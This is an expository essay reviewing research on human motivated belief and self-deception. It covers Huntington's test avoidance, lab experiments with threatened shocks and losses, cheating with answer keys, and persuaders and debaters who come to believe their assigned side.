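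Standard theory can't explain why someone with unmistakable signs would think she has a 52% risk, though it can accommodate low uptake of the test, because people also neglect useful chores such as sorting out their pensions. For the theory to explain why a person with a 90% risk would plan for good health, preparing for an illness that never comes must be at least nine times as bad as failing to prepare for one that does. As a crude check, Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and half chose each. They were also fairly evenly divided about having children too early or too late. The survey didn't measure how strongly people felt, and the respondents weren't at risk of Huntington's.

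People also seem to want the test most when they would learn the least from it. In another study, 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to take the test. Oster and colleagues suggest that by then these people had no pleasant belief to protect, and that proof of the disease helped with things like disability claims. But they had to add the value of proof to the model as a separate assumption.

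Their model doesn't fit all the data either. It correctly predicts that people will be too optimistic, but not the specific risks they report. With the numbers above, it predicts that Ruth will feel certain she is healthy until her risk passes 92%, and will then put her risk at 50%. Real participants mostly gave answers in between, and few said zero.

### Who chooses the belief

The obvious objection, as with intentional self-deception, is that nobody can knowingly choose a false belief. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is unconscious and hard-wired, and that people never see the true probabilities. They suggest that people may start with an optimistic impression and then think harder when more is at stake.

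This reply works less well for the decision to avoid a test. Suppose Ruth sincerely believes she has a 60% chance of being healthy, and her comfort is proportional to this chance, and so is 0.6. She thinks the test has a 60% chance of raising her comfort to 1 and a 40% chance of lowering it to 0, which still averages 0.6. As far as she can tell, the test wouldn't lower her comfort on average and would improve her plans, so she should take it. Brunnermeier and Parker recognize this, and say that the people in their model wouldn't choose to delay finding out.

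Oster and colleagues get a different result because they assume that people use their true risk to decide about the test *before* they adopt a belief. Some part of Ruth must therefore know that her risk is 50% and that the test would spoil a comforting belief she is about to form. This is uncomfortably close to the divided mind that Donald Davidson proposed.

Ruth could also avoid the test without any false belief. Suppose a 60% chance of being healthy feels nearly as good as certainty, so that her comfort is 0.8 instead of 0.6. The test would then lower her expected comfort from 0.8 to 0.6, and she might reasonably refuse it. Botond Kőszegi proposed a similar model in 2003. Oster and colleagues think it fits their data worse, partly because it leaves people's beliefs accurate. But we've seen that the participants without symptoms, whose refusal most needs explaining, may have had roughly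 accurate beliefs. Kőszegi's model seems to explain their refusal at least as well.

Pessimists are also hard to explain. Brunnermeier and Parker's model produces some in an example where investors can bet for or against an asset that has a 75% chance of paying off. In equilibrium, 78% of the investors think the chance is 82%, and the other 22% think it is 38%. But the second group has bet against the asset, so these investors are also optimistic about their own bets. This makes them different from chronic worriers, who expect bad things to happen to themselves.

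The theory that worriers are protecting themselves from disappointment suggests repairing the model by assuming that people feel worse when an outcome falls short of what they expected and better when it exceeds it. This adds a penalty of b(q − p) to the simplified formula, and the best distortion becomes (a − b) ÷ (2c). If a is 0.1, b is 0.16 and c is 0.5, the best distortion is −0.06, so someone with a 50% chance of a good outcome should believe the chance is 44%. Solovey and colleagues found some indirect support for this among 54 students. The more anxious students updated their beliefs more after good news but not after bad news, which would be expected if relief is especially rewarding for them.

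But if researchers can choose a and b freely for each person, the repaired theory fits optimists, pessimists and realists equally well, so it explains very little. They would have to measure how much someone enjoys anticipation and dislikes disappointment before predicting what she believes.

### How a learner would differ from the optimum

To find the best belief, a brain would need to know the true probability, the pleasure of anticipation and the harm mistakes would do, and Brunnermeier and Parker don't describe a mechanism for calculating them. Natural selection might have produced a general preference for pleasant expectations, but it can't have adjusted anyone's beliefs to a genetic test from 1993. Reward learning could adjust them somewhat within a lifetime, if a few conditions hold.

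First, a pleasant belief would have to act as a reward in the brain. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot (2020) argue in *The value of beliefs* that it does. In monkeys, the same dopamine neurons respond in a similar way when the animal gets more water or more information than it expected. Scans of people show comparable signals, which also depend on how likely the information is to be good news. Neurons in another region, the orbitofrontal cortex, represent water and information differently, so the brain does distinguish between the two.

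But most of this evidence is about seeking information. Monkeys, rats and pigeons look for early news of rewards they can't influence, and some animals give up part of the reward to get it. People who avoid the Huntington's test do the opposite. Bromberg-Martin and Sharot can explain this, because they think people value both certainty and good news, and the test offers certainty at the risk of very bad news. But they also report that people often want information more when it is likely to be good, which would suggest that testing should rise as risk falls. Oster's symptom-free participants had only about a 12% risk by their early fifties, yet they were no more likely to get tested than younger ones.

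A second condition is that the learner must feel the harm from her mistakes as well as the comfort of her beliefs. Ruth's comfort comes immediately, but the harm from planning the wrong retirement may come twenty years later, when she is unlikely to connect it with her earlier belief. If only a fraction f of the harm affects what she learns, she will settle on a distortion of a ÷ (2fc). In the original example, the distortion is 0.20 if f is one half, and the pleasure equals the harm. If f is one fifth, the distortion is 0.50, which gives her 0.05 in pleasure and 0.125 in harm, so she would have been better off with an accurate belief.

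If reward learning leads people to refuse the test, many of them may be making a mistake, because they learned from the comfort of refusing but not from most of the harm. Oster and colleagues conclude instead that people who refuse aren't making a mistake, and warn against accidentally revealing someone's genetic status, since it could make that person worse off.

Learned beliefs should be closer to the optimum where errors show up quickly and often. Brunnermeier and Parker expect people who face the same problem repeatedly to judge it more accurately, and they point out that weather forecasters and bookmakers predict very well. But they also cite evidence that this accuracy doesn't come from repetition, which a learning account would have trouble explaining.

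Most people decide about a Huntington's test without having faced anything quite like it. If their reaction is learned, they must have learned it in other situations, such as putting off dental appointments or checking exam results. The resulting habit would suit the stakes of those situations, whereas an optimal believer would respond to the stakes of the Huntington's test. If regulators approve the gene therapy AMT-130, for example, staying untested could become much more harmful. An optimal believer should then reconsider at once, while a habit might take longer to fade. The two would be hard to tell apart in practice, because a treatment would also make a bad result less frightening, and doctors would probably encourage more people to get tested.

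A learner who changes her beliefs in small steps can also get stuck. In the investment example, believing 82% and believing 38% are equally good, and the beliefs in between are worse. A slight change in the asset's price would make one of the two better, but someone who had settled on the other would have to pass through still worse beliefs to reach the better one. Two people with the same tastes and prospects could therefore remain an optimist and a pessimist because they started with different beliefs.

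## Judging evidence under threat of a shock or with an assigned goal

People at risk of Huntington's disease differ from everyone else in many ways, so their optimism alone can't show that dread distorts beliefs. A more direct test is to give people something unpleasant to dread for a few seconds. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, did this in four experiments with 1,114 people, then compared losses with gains in a fifth experiment with 600 more.

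In the first experiment, 60 people at a laboratory in Amsterdam had one wrist connected to a machine that gave electric shocks. They adjusted the shock until they rated its pain 7 to 9 out of 10. On each of 216 trials, a striped patch flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt was safe and which could lead to a shock. When the dangerous tilt appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, whatever they answered.

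No answer could prevent a shock and accurate answers earned a bonus, so the sensible strategy was to report what one saw. But believing that the pattern was the safe one would make those eight seconds more relaxing. People who convinced themselves of this would make more mistakes with dangerous patterns and fewer with safe ones. Participants were right 72.3% of the time with safe patterns and 68.6% with dangerous ones. Each tilt was the dangerous one on some trials, so a general tendency to see left or right tilts can't explain the difference. The effect also appeared in a second group of 50 people.

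The other three experiments took place online and used the threat of losing money instead. In one, participants could start with £25 and lose £5 at a time, while an animation showed a bag of money exploding.

| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Drop in accuracy for threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Judge the tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Judge the tilt of one patch | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 points |
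| 3 | 426 | Judge which way eight patches mostly tilt | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | Judge whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |

Across all four experiments, people were right about 78% of the time with safe patterns and 70% with threatening ones. The bias was larger for harder patterns in every experiment. In the first, it was about 8 points for the hardest tilt and about 2.5 for the two easier ones.

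These experiments test the effect of distress about the future separately from the wish to think well of oneself. The tilt of a striped patch doesn't insult participants the way being in the bottom half on an IQ test does. If participants wanted to believe they had sharp eyes, that would be a reason to judge both kinds of pattern accurately.

Engelmann and colleagues also tested three other explanations. The bias didn't seem to come from people thinking they could avoid a loss by answering correctly. In the three online experiments, the 81% who correctly said afterwards that their answers had no effect on losses showed a bias of 8.3 points, compared with 9.7 for the rest (not a significant difference). Nor did fear seem to have simply made people careless. Carelessness should have affected easy patterns most, because people recognize those most clearly as dangerous, but they were affected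 least. People also seemed to believe the answers they gave, rather than just choosing safe ones. The first experiment asked how confident they were, with payments that rewarded honesty, and their stated beliefs were about as biased as their answers.

### What payment for accuracy changed

If people weigh the comfort of a false belief against the harm it does, as in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, they should deceive themselves less when mistakes do more harm. The bonus for a correct answer varied by a factor of up to 200, from £0.05 to £10. In the second experiment, the bias was 16.6 points when the bonus was £0.10 and 17.0 when it was £8. People did notice the money, since they took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder when the bonus was large, but trying harder didn't help them see a brief flash any better. Engelmann and colleagues cite a similar finding by Simmons and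 Massey that payments of up to $50 didn't correct football fans' excessive hopes for their own team.

Effort was more useful in the dot experiment, where people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Afterwards, 53% said they had never counted, and the bonus made no significant difference to their bias. Among the 38% who sometimes counted, a large bonus reduced the bias. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time and had no significant bias. So money seems to help when it gets people to collect better evidence. But this compares people who chose to count with people who didn't, and the bonus had no significant effect on bias in the experiment as a whole.

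The size of the threat also had little effect on the bias. Raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 increased average anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but the bias grew by only 2.7 points, which wasn't significant. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception is close to automatic, and that people can do it freely up to a limit set by how clear the evidence is, but not beyond it.

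That may be right, but the bias also cost people less than Engelmann and colleagues' estimate suggests. They put the cost at £0.87 in the second experiment, or about ten minutes' pay on the website where participants were recruited. This figure counts only the loss patterns, and with safe patterns the same bias pushed people towards the right answer. Averaged over both, accuracy was only 2.7 points lower than in trials where nobody could lose anything, and 2.7% of an £8 bonus is about 22p. A mild bias mostly changes people's answers when the evidence is nearly balanced, and the less likely answer is then almost as likely to be right as the other.

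If people learn the bias through reward, almost nothing in the task would have limited it. Any relief from seeing a safe pattern came immediately, but participants didn't find out after each trial whether they had been right, and would have had little to regret even if they had found out.

### Losses and missed gains

The fifth experiment used the same striped patches but framed the money as either losses or gains. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time a loss pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time a gain pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with about £8.

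People in the loss group were about 14 points less accurate for the patterns that cost them money. The bias was reversed in the gain group, where people were about 5 points more accurate when the pattern brought them nothing, as if they were pessimists. Some of them may have been using the accuracy bonus as insurance, which Barron also considered in the urn experiment. Participants who described themselves as risk-seeking should care less about insurance, and among them the reversal was small and no longer significant.

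This result could explain why earlier lab experiments found so little wishful thinking, since nearly all of them offered gains. Coutts, for example, found it in only one of three tasks. The result also fits the belief update task, where the bias was larger for unpleasant events than for pleasant ones.

Engelmann and colleagues conclude that negative emotions such as anxiety are an important driver of biased judgment. The loss group reported more anxiety than the gain group, but only 3.32 compared with 2.88. That gap is smaller than the gap in anxiety between people facing £0.10 and £5 losses, whose biases barely differed. Anxious participants tended to be more biased in general, but the correlation was weak. So it seems that the threat of a loss matters, but that reported distress poorly predicts how much people will distort what they see.

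### Treating a feeling as information

In 2024, David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued that fear and hope could be part of reasoning, though they usually look like interference with it. In five experiments, they studied how people with the same starting beliefs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence after being given opposite goals. They propose that people treat their own feelings as extra evidence, which tends to support the conclusion that suits their goal.

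Suppose two law students, Priya and Tom, read the same burglary file and both think there is a 50% chance that the defendant is guilty. A coin toss then makes Priya the prosecutor and Tom the defence lawyer. On Melnikoff and Strohminger's account, roughly the following happens.

1. The goal changes how an event feels. A conviction would now be a success for Priya and a failure for Tom, so imagining it is pleasant for her and unpleasant for him.
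2. The feeling differs from what they expected. Neither expected to care much about a stranger's conviction. The difference between how something feels and how a person expected it to feel is called an affective prediction error. If they both expected 0 on a scale from −10 to 10, and conviction feels like +4 to Priya and −4 to Tom, these are also their errors.
3. They treat the error as information. People normally feel better about convicting the guilty than the innocent, so Priya takes her pleasant surprise as a sign that the defendant did it. Tom takes his unpleasant surprise as a sign that he didn't.

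If Priya assumes that she would be pleasantly surprised 60% of the time with a guilty defendant and 30% with an innocent one, her surprise doubles the odds of guilt and raises her estimate from 50% to 67%. If Tom assumes that an unpleasant surprise is half as likely with a guilty defendant as with an innocent one, his unpleasant surprise lowers his estimate to 33%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and their disagreement isn't irrational in itself, because neither can feel what the other feels, so they have different information.

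Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, call the evidence for this account compelling, but they had some trouble reproducing the results. They fully reproduced those of the first two experiments after working out the statistical models from the published results and rewriting some of the code. They partly reproduced those of the third and fifth. The data for the fourth weren't in the public archive, and the folder with its name seemed to contain the fifth experiment instead. The findings of the first three held up when they included participants who had failed attention checks. This is reassuring about the calculations, but Borghi and Shankar didn't collect new data, so they can't show whether the effects would appear in other people.

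### What the feeling would have to be evidence of

Priya's two percentages are the weak point in her reasoning. She would have liked the idea of a conviction whatever was in the file, because she is the prosecutor, so her feeling is mainly evidence of how the coin landed. The percentages might be reasonable for a bystander who likes the idea of a conviction and can't say why, because perhaps she noticed something in the file that she hasn't put into words.

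Suppose prosecutors are pleasantly surprised 90% of the time when the defendant is guilty and 80% of the time when he is innocent. A pleasant surprise should raise Priya's estimate that he is guilty from 50% to only 53%. An unpleasant surprise would be much more informative, because prosecutors feel it 10% of the time with guilty defendants and 20% of the time with innocent ones. It should lower her estimate to 33%.

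A Bayesian can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction on average. Priya, for example, has an 85% chance of ending up at 53% and a 15% chance of ending up at 33%, which averages out to the 50% she started with. If she knew that her feelings would make her more confident of guilt on average, she should have been more confident already. So feelings that reliably favour a person's own side can persuade her only if she doesn't realize they do.

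Melnikoff and Strohminger's claim therefore holds in a limited form. People may be combining their feelings with the evidence correctly while being wrong about where the feelings come from. This plausibly describes someone who deceives herself without intending to. But her belief is still motivated, because she would have believed the opposite if the coin had landed the other way.

The claim may also become too easy to defend, because someone free to choose the assumptions can make almost any change of mind follow Bayes' rule. Researchers could test it more strictly by asking people beforehand what they think their feelings indicate, then checking whether their beliefs change by the amount this implies. They could also remind Priya that her feelings come from the coin toss. If she is treating them as evidence, she should then discount them.

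In Rigoli's model, by contrast, Priya's mind could correctly arrive at 50% and still adopt the more valuable belief that the defendant is guilty. Her confidence would also depend on value, because the model defines confidence as the gap in expected value between the chosen belief and the next best one. Reminding her of the coin toss should make little difference unless it changes the value of the belief, but paying her for accuracy should reduce her bias. Large bonuses did not reduce the bias in Engelmann and colleagues' experiment with flashed patterns, which fits poorly with Rigoli's model.

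The shock and loss experiments are also relevant to the Bayesian account. A Bayesian's average belief that a pattern is dangerous should match the true rate, which was 50%. In the first experiment, participants' average belief was 48.6%. The gap is small but statistically significant, and Engelmann and colleagues take it as evidence that the participants weren't Bayesians.

Affective prediction errors ought to shrink with practice as well. A lawyer who is pleasantly surprised by the thought of winning in her first case should know by her twentieth that winning feels good. Other researchers found in experiments with about 1,800 Americans that people got better at predicting their feelings with practice, but that practice without reporting those feelings didn't have the same benefit. If surprise caused the bias in the loss experiments, we might expect the bias to fade, at least where participants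 regularly reported their anxiety. They did so in the second and fourth experiments, and the bias didn't change significantly over time. This is only mild evidence against this explanation, because rating one's anxiety after eight trials is different from predicting it and then comparing the prediction with the feeling.

### Seeing and merely saying

Someone who reports a safe pattern may have seen one, or may have seen very little and leaned towards the answer she preferred. Psychologists have argued for decades over which of these explains experiments where people report seeing what they want to see. In one by Balcetis and Dunning, people shown a figure that could be a B or a 13 tended to report the reading that would get them a nicer drink. But the figure had no correct reading, so the researchers couldn't pay for accuracy, and participants may have thought their answer decided what they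 got to drink.

In 2019, Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues used brain scans of 30 people to try to separate the two explanations. Participants looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene, such as a landscape, and earned 10 cents for correctly saying which was stronger. Before each picture, a teammate bet on the answer. The participant won 40 cents if the bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong, whatever her own answer. When the teammate bet on a face, she therefore had a reason to hope for a face but no reason to report one unless she saw it.

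People leaned towards the answer they hoped for. The word "face" in the bet might have made them think of faces, so on other trials the bet came from an opponent, and the participant won money if the bet was wrong. On those trials, people leaned away from the answer in the bet, which the influence of a word can't explain. The more biased participants earned less. Another 28 people who did the task without being scanned behaved the same way.

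Leong and colleagues used a model to distinguish a bias in what people see from a bias in how they answer. In the model, evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person then answers. A bias toward answering "face" moves the starting point closer to the "face" threshold, while a bias in perception makes evidence for a face build up faster. Both biases make "face" answers more common, but they affect response times differently.

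A model with both biases fitted best, though only slightly better than a model with biased evidence alone. It fitted much better than a model with a biased starting point alone. Support for a biased starting point was also weaker, since the 95% interval for that bias just included zero.

Faster accumulation might still reflect a growing urge to give one answer, so Leong and colleagues used the brain scans to check whether visual processing had also changed. They trained a program to tell from activity in visual areas whether someone was looking at a face or a scene. By this measure, participants' brain activity was slightly more scene-like when they hoped for a scene, though this result was fairly weak (p = 0.04). People with a larger shift in brain activity also gave more biased answers (correlation of 0.69). The starting-point bias was instead related to activity in the nucleus accumbens,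 a small region involved in anticipating reward. On trials where people went on to give the answer they wanted, this region was already more active before the picture appeared.

A review of this research, *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, concludes that motivation biases both perception and action, through different systems in the brain. Some of the bias in perception may come from attention. Leong and colleagues also found more activity in areas that control attention, so people may have been looking harder for the features they hoped to find, which would fit well with reinforced thinking.

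Leong's participants lost 40 cents when the unwanted category appeared, so they were hoping to avoid a loss as well as to win. Leong's result therefore need not conflict with the fifth experiment by Engelmann and colleagues, who found no bias for gains.

### Present feelings and past rewards

In most of these experiments, a bet, threat or goal biases people's judgment while it is in effect. In Leong's task, the bet could change from one picture to the next, and the bias changed with it. Engelmann and colleagues switched which pattern was dangerous every few trials, and people became worse at recognizing whichever one was dangerous at the time. Priya's belief would also come from a goal she had only just received. None of these biases required people to learn during the experiment that one answer was more comforting than the other.

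If participants had been learning the bias, it should have grown with practice, because each time they persuaded themselves that a pattern was safe, they would have been rewarded with a few seconds of relief. Engelmann and colleagues found no consistent trend. The bias was higher in later trials of the third experiment and didn't change significantly in the second or fourth. In the shock experiment, it fell by more than half from the first half to the second, although this could be chance (p = 0.10). The shocks and losses that participants suffered had no detectable effect on their later bias in any of the four experiments.

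This is some evidence against *fast* learning. The shock experiment had 216 trials, more than twice as many as Lefebvre's participants needed to learn which symbols paid. But adults already have decades of practice at reassuring themselves, and another hour may add little. The bias was also fairly stable within each person. In the online experiments, people's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half, and a minority leaned towards the threatening answer. People who said they usually expect the worst tended to be less biased, at least among participants who had found the instructions easy to follow. Such differences could be inborn, or people could have learned them long before they took part.

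Only a much older experiment tested whether past rewards change what people see later. In 1943, Roy Schafer and Gardner Murphy showed people drawings of faces in profile, giving them money when one profile appeared and taking money away when another did. They then joined the two profiles along a shared outline, so that viewers tended to see one face or the other. People more often reported seeing the face that had brought them money.

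If this is right, a history of reward gave people a bias they hadn't had before, which is the kind of evidence needed to support reinforced thinking. But Irvin Rock and Frederick Fleck failed to replicate the result in 1950, and although some later psychologists reported more success, the effect never became reliable enough to be strong evidence. Participants may also have seen both faces and named the one they liked, which is the problem Leong's model was meant to solve. And because the money came with the profile regardless of what they did, they may have learned to like a face without learning a new way of looking.

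## Cheats and persuaders who come to believe themselves

Schafer and Murphy's viewers did nothing to earn the money that came with a face, but a student who copies from an answer key produces her flattering score herself and knows how she did it. If she then expects to do nearly as well without the key, she is disregarding her own knowledge that she copied.

*Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception* (Chance, Norton and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on whether people who cheat come to deceive themselves. In the first, 76 students took a maths test, and half had an answer key at the bottom of the page. All the students then predicted their scores on a longer test that would have no key. According to National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves*, those who'd had the key predicted 81% on average and the others 72%.

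The other three experiments used ten general-knowledge questions and had 131, 78 and 136 participants. People with the key scored much higher on the first test. They then looked through a second test, which had no key, and predicted scores at least 0.71 standard deviations higher than the other group predicted. They did no better than the other group when they took it.

Chance and colleagues tested whether people who'd had the answer key were predicting high scores only to keep up appearances, since a low prediction would come close to admitting they had cheated. They offered one group up to $20, depending on how well they did on the second test and how accurately they had predicted their score. People who'd had the key still predicted scores that were too high, and earned less as a result. In the last experiment, some participants received a certificate for their above-average scores. This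 raised the predictions of people who'd had the key but not those of the others.

People don't seem to anticipate this effect. Another 36 participants, who only imagined taking the first test with the key, expected the key to raise their score on that test but not to raise their expectations for the next one.

### How honest scores wear the belief down

To see how long the inflated belief lasts, which a single later test can't show, Chance, Gino and colleagues (2015), in *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, gave 71 people four tests of ten questions each and paid 25 cents per correct answer. Half had an answer key on the first test only, with a note that they could check their answers but should do their own work. Participants marked each test before predicting their score on the next. The table gives the averages.

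| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had the key: predicted | – | 6.28 | 5.72 | 5.53 |
| Had the key: scored | 7.89 | 4.94 | 5.06 | 5.11 |
| Never had the key: predicted | – | 5.46 | 5.06 | 5.03 |
| Never had the key: scored | 4.51 | 5.00 | 4.77 | 4.86 |

The people who'd had the key overpredicted by 1.34 points on Test 2, 0.66 on Test 3 and 0.42 on Test 4, where the gap was no longer significant.

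This looks like ordinary learning from prediction errors. After scoring 1.34 points less than they expected, people lowered their next prediction by 0.56, which is a learning rate of about 0.42. After the next disappointment the rate was about 0.29. (These are rough figures, because people had also seen the new questions.)

The group with the answer key scored 3.38 points higher at first than the other group, and their next prediction was 0.82 points higher, so about a quarter of the undeserved points carried over into the prediction. People apparently discounted the copied answers, but not nearly enough.

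Reward isn't needed to explain the downward part of this curve, since honest scores are enough to correct a wrong expectation. The 25 cents rewarded people for copying, whether or not they believed they had known the answers. If reward affects the belief itself, it probably does so when people decide how much credit to take, because taking credit feels good. The certificate fits this idea, since it raised people's expectations without giving them any information about what they knew without the key. The personality results fit too. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about flattering self-deception overpredicted more on Test 2 (a correlation of 0.40), while scores on a measure of wanting to impress others made no significant difference.

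In a second experiment, Chance and colleagues gave 80 of 148 people a key on both Test 1 and Test 3. These people overpredicted their Test 4 scores by 0.47 points, and the researchers concluded that the second chance to cheat had revived the self-deception. I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ 

The evidence for a revival is weak, though. In the first experiment, people who never got a second key overpredicted Test 4 by 0.42 points, almost as much as the 0.47 points for those who did. The 0.47 result was statistically significant largely because that group was more than twice as big.

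Liu, Ding and colleagues provide better evidence in *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025). They had 79 students in China judge which side of a picture contained more red dots, with 20 pictures per test and a small payment for each correct answer. Everyone did three rounds of four tests, and about half had an answer key on the first test of every round. After the second and third tests, students got no feedback in one round, heard that they were below average in another, and learned their exact score in the remaining round. The table shows how much higher the key group's predictions were than the other group's.

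| Feedback | Test 2 (before any feedback) | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.23 |
| "Below average" | 2.21 | 1.44 | 1.87 |
| Exact score | 2.05 | 0.36 | −0.26 |

Most of the inflation disappeared after one exact score but persisted after vague criticism. It returned to about 2 points with each new answer key, so students hadn't learned to discount copied answers. If each undeserved success strengthened a habit of taking credit, the inflation should have grown over the rounds, but it didn't. Three rounds may be too few to see such growth, and the rounds also differed in feedback.

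Liu and colleagues also ran a version with 64 students and no payment per correct answer. Those students copied less, and their predictions were less inflated. But in the rounds without feedback, a similar share of undeserved points carried over, 32% without the payment and 28% with it. The payment seems to have encouraged copying without making people take more credit for what they copied.

### Failed replications and honest mistakes

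*People who cheat on tests accurately predict their performance on future tests*, by Undorf, Mah and colleagues, reports four preregistered experiments with 494 people in total. Participants used the answer key in all four. In three, they predicted their overall score. They were overconfident afterwards in only one of these, which was run in classrooms with Chance's original questions, and the overconfidence was gone one test later. The combined data on overall scores were about 33 times more likely if cheating caused no overconfidence than if it did.

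This is strong evidence that the effect is fragile, but it doesn't quite rule the effect out. Undorf and colleagues checked whether people's predictions exceeded their scores, and with the easier questions in the last two experiments, people mostly underpredicted. Someone whose expectation rose from too low to about right would therefore count as accurate. In one experiment, people who'd had an answer key on the first test predicted their next two scores accurately and then underpredicted the fourth, as they would if the key had raised expectations that were otherwise too low and the effect then faded.

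In 2015, Chance and colleagues relied on overprediction being significant in one group and not in the other. Judging from their published figures, the difference between the groups on Test 2 (1.34 against 0.46 points) isn't itself significant (p is about 0.08). Independent replications also matter more than usual here because, in 2021, the journal that published the 2011 experiments retracted a different paper on dishonesty, co-authored by Gino and Ariely, that contained fabricated data.

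Even if the effect is real, it could be an honest mistake. One question was "What is the only mammal that truly flies?" With "bat" at the bottom of the page, it's hard to tell whether you would have thought of it yourself. Once people have heard an answer, they often feel they knew it all along, whether or not they cheated.

The Psychologist reports on a study that used questions so hard that nobody in a pilot group got any right. When the answers were on the screen, participants got 14% right, and they were more likely to say they had known those answers all along. A comparison group saw each answer just after responding, with no chance to cheat. This is the right kind of comparison, because exposure to the answers alone couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

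Chance and colleagues suggest another test, in which people watch someone else use an answer key and then predict that person's next score. If observers overestimate the score as much as the cheaters do, people are bad at judging how well copied answers predict a later score, and the false belief is not motivated.

### Paying people to persuade

Trivers hypothesized that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. If so, people should become more confident when they have someone to persuade, and the extra confidence should make them more persuasive. Researchers can test these two predictions separately.

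Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, ran an experiment with 288 people in Munich. Participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, with payments that rewarded honesty.

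The people who expected to persuade someone put their chances at 62.0%, compared with 57.8% for the others. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and wasn't significant without one very pessimistic member of the comparison group. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. Across both experiments, the difference was about 6 points, or 0.31 standard deviations.

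Both groups had the same reasons to enjoy thinking themselves clever, so the pleasure of a flattering belief doesn't easily explain the difference between them. With a €3 prize for accuracy, exaggerating by 6 points also costs only about half a cent on average.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers needed to change people's confidence without changing their ability. They showed each persuader a coloured ball that indicated correctly, 75% of the time, whether they were in the top two, so some people got good or bad news by mistake. Each persuader then told each employer, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. For every extra point of private confidence that came from the ball, employers rated the persuader's chance about 0.32 points higher. Most of this effect remained after the researchers allowed for the number the persuader had stated, so employers may also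 have picked up on people's manner.

At that rate, a 6-point shift in confidence would raise an employer's rating by only about 2 points. Trivers's reasoning also implies that sincere confidence should matter more to people who are good at spotting lies. Confidence did not significantly raise the ratings given by employers who had taken a three-minute course in lie detection. But few persuaders in those sessions got misleading news, so this result is hard to interpret.

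Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in written persuasion. People overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. They also searched for information in ways likely to bring good news about themselves. The effect on belief was only 0.11 standard deviations.

### Debaters who argue a side they didn't choose

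Competitive debaters persuade people regularly and care about winning, and organisers assign them a side at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Debaters learned the topic and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and then answered surveys before and after an hour-long debate.

One debate topic was whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. The survey asked how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents in a 2018 poll thought Europe's passport-free zone had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If true, this would favor one side of the debate.

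Before the tournament, the two sides held the same beliefs about such facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7.2 percentage points in the direction of the side they had to argue. They also differed by 5.9 points on how likely their own side was to win in the other rooms, so the shift wasn't just confidence in their own speaking. Both figures are gaps between opponents, so each side had moved only about half that far. When debaters divided money between charities, their side had no significant effect on the split before the debate and a small effect afterwards.

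Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't bring the debaters' views closer. After the debate, the gap between the two sides was 5.1 points for facts and 7.9 for confidence, and neither had changed significantly. Debaters could list more of their opponents' arguments than before, so they had been listening.

One mundane reason may be that debaters did not allow for how one-sidedly they had searched for arguments. They came up with nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence.

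The evidence that believing helps is weaker here than in the Munich experiment. Judges gave slightly higher scores to debaters who happened to be assigned a side that matched their existing beliefs, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10).

The effects are also much smaller than earlier laboratory work suggested. Schwardmann and colleagues list seven laboratory studies with an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for their own three measures. They know of only one exact replication among the seven, and it found about half the original effect.

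### Strategy or habit

People may have an inborn capacity to deceive themselves when it would help them persuade others. This hypothesis makes different predictions from the hypotheses that reward strengthens the belief during the experiment or that people learned self-deception as a habit long before it.

| | Inborn strategy | Learned during the experiment | Habit learned earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
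| Does the belief shift before any payoff? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it last once there is nobody left to persuade? | Not if it is costly | Yes, until experience corrects it | Probably, for a while |
| Does it grow with practice? | It needn't | Yes | Yes, until the habit is fully formed |

In Munich, beliefs shifted before the first interview, and the debaters' beliefs shifted before anyone had spoken on the topic. So people can't have learned these particular beliefs by being rewarded for persuading someone of them. But everyone in these experiments had been arguing with parents, friends and teachers since childhood, and an old habit from those arguments would produce the same timing.

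Persistence is less informative. At the two online tournaments, debaters answered the original factual questions again on the second day, and the gap was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates. Most of those debates were over, so a purely strategic belief was of little further use. But nobody had told the debaters the right answers, and holding on to a wrong one did them little harm. Liu's students also kept much of their inflated confidence until they saw an exact score.

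Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no significant effect on either gap. The bias therefore looks more like a habit than a careful weighing of costs and benefits, although even with the larger prize it cost debaters only about €2 on average.

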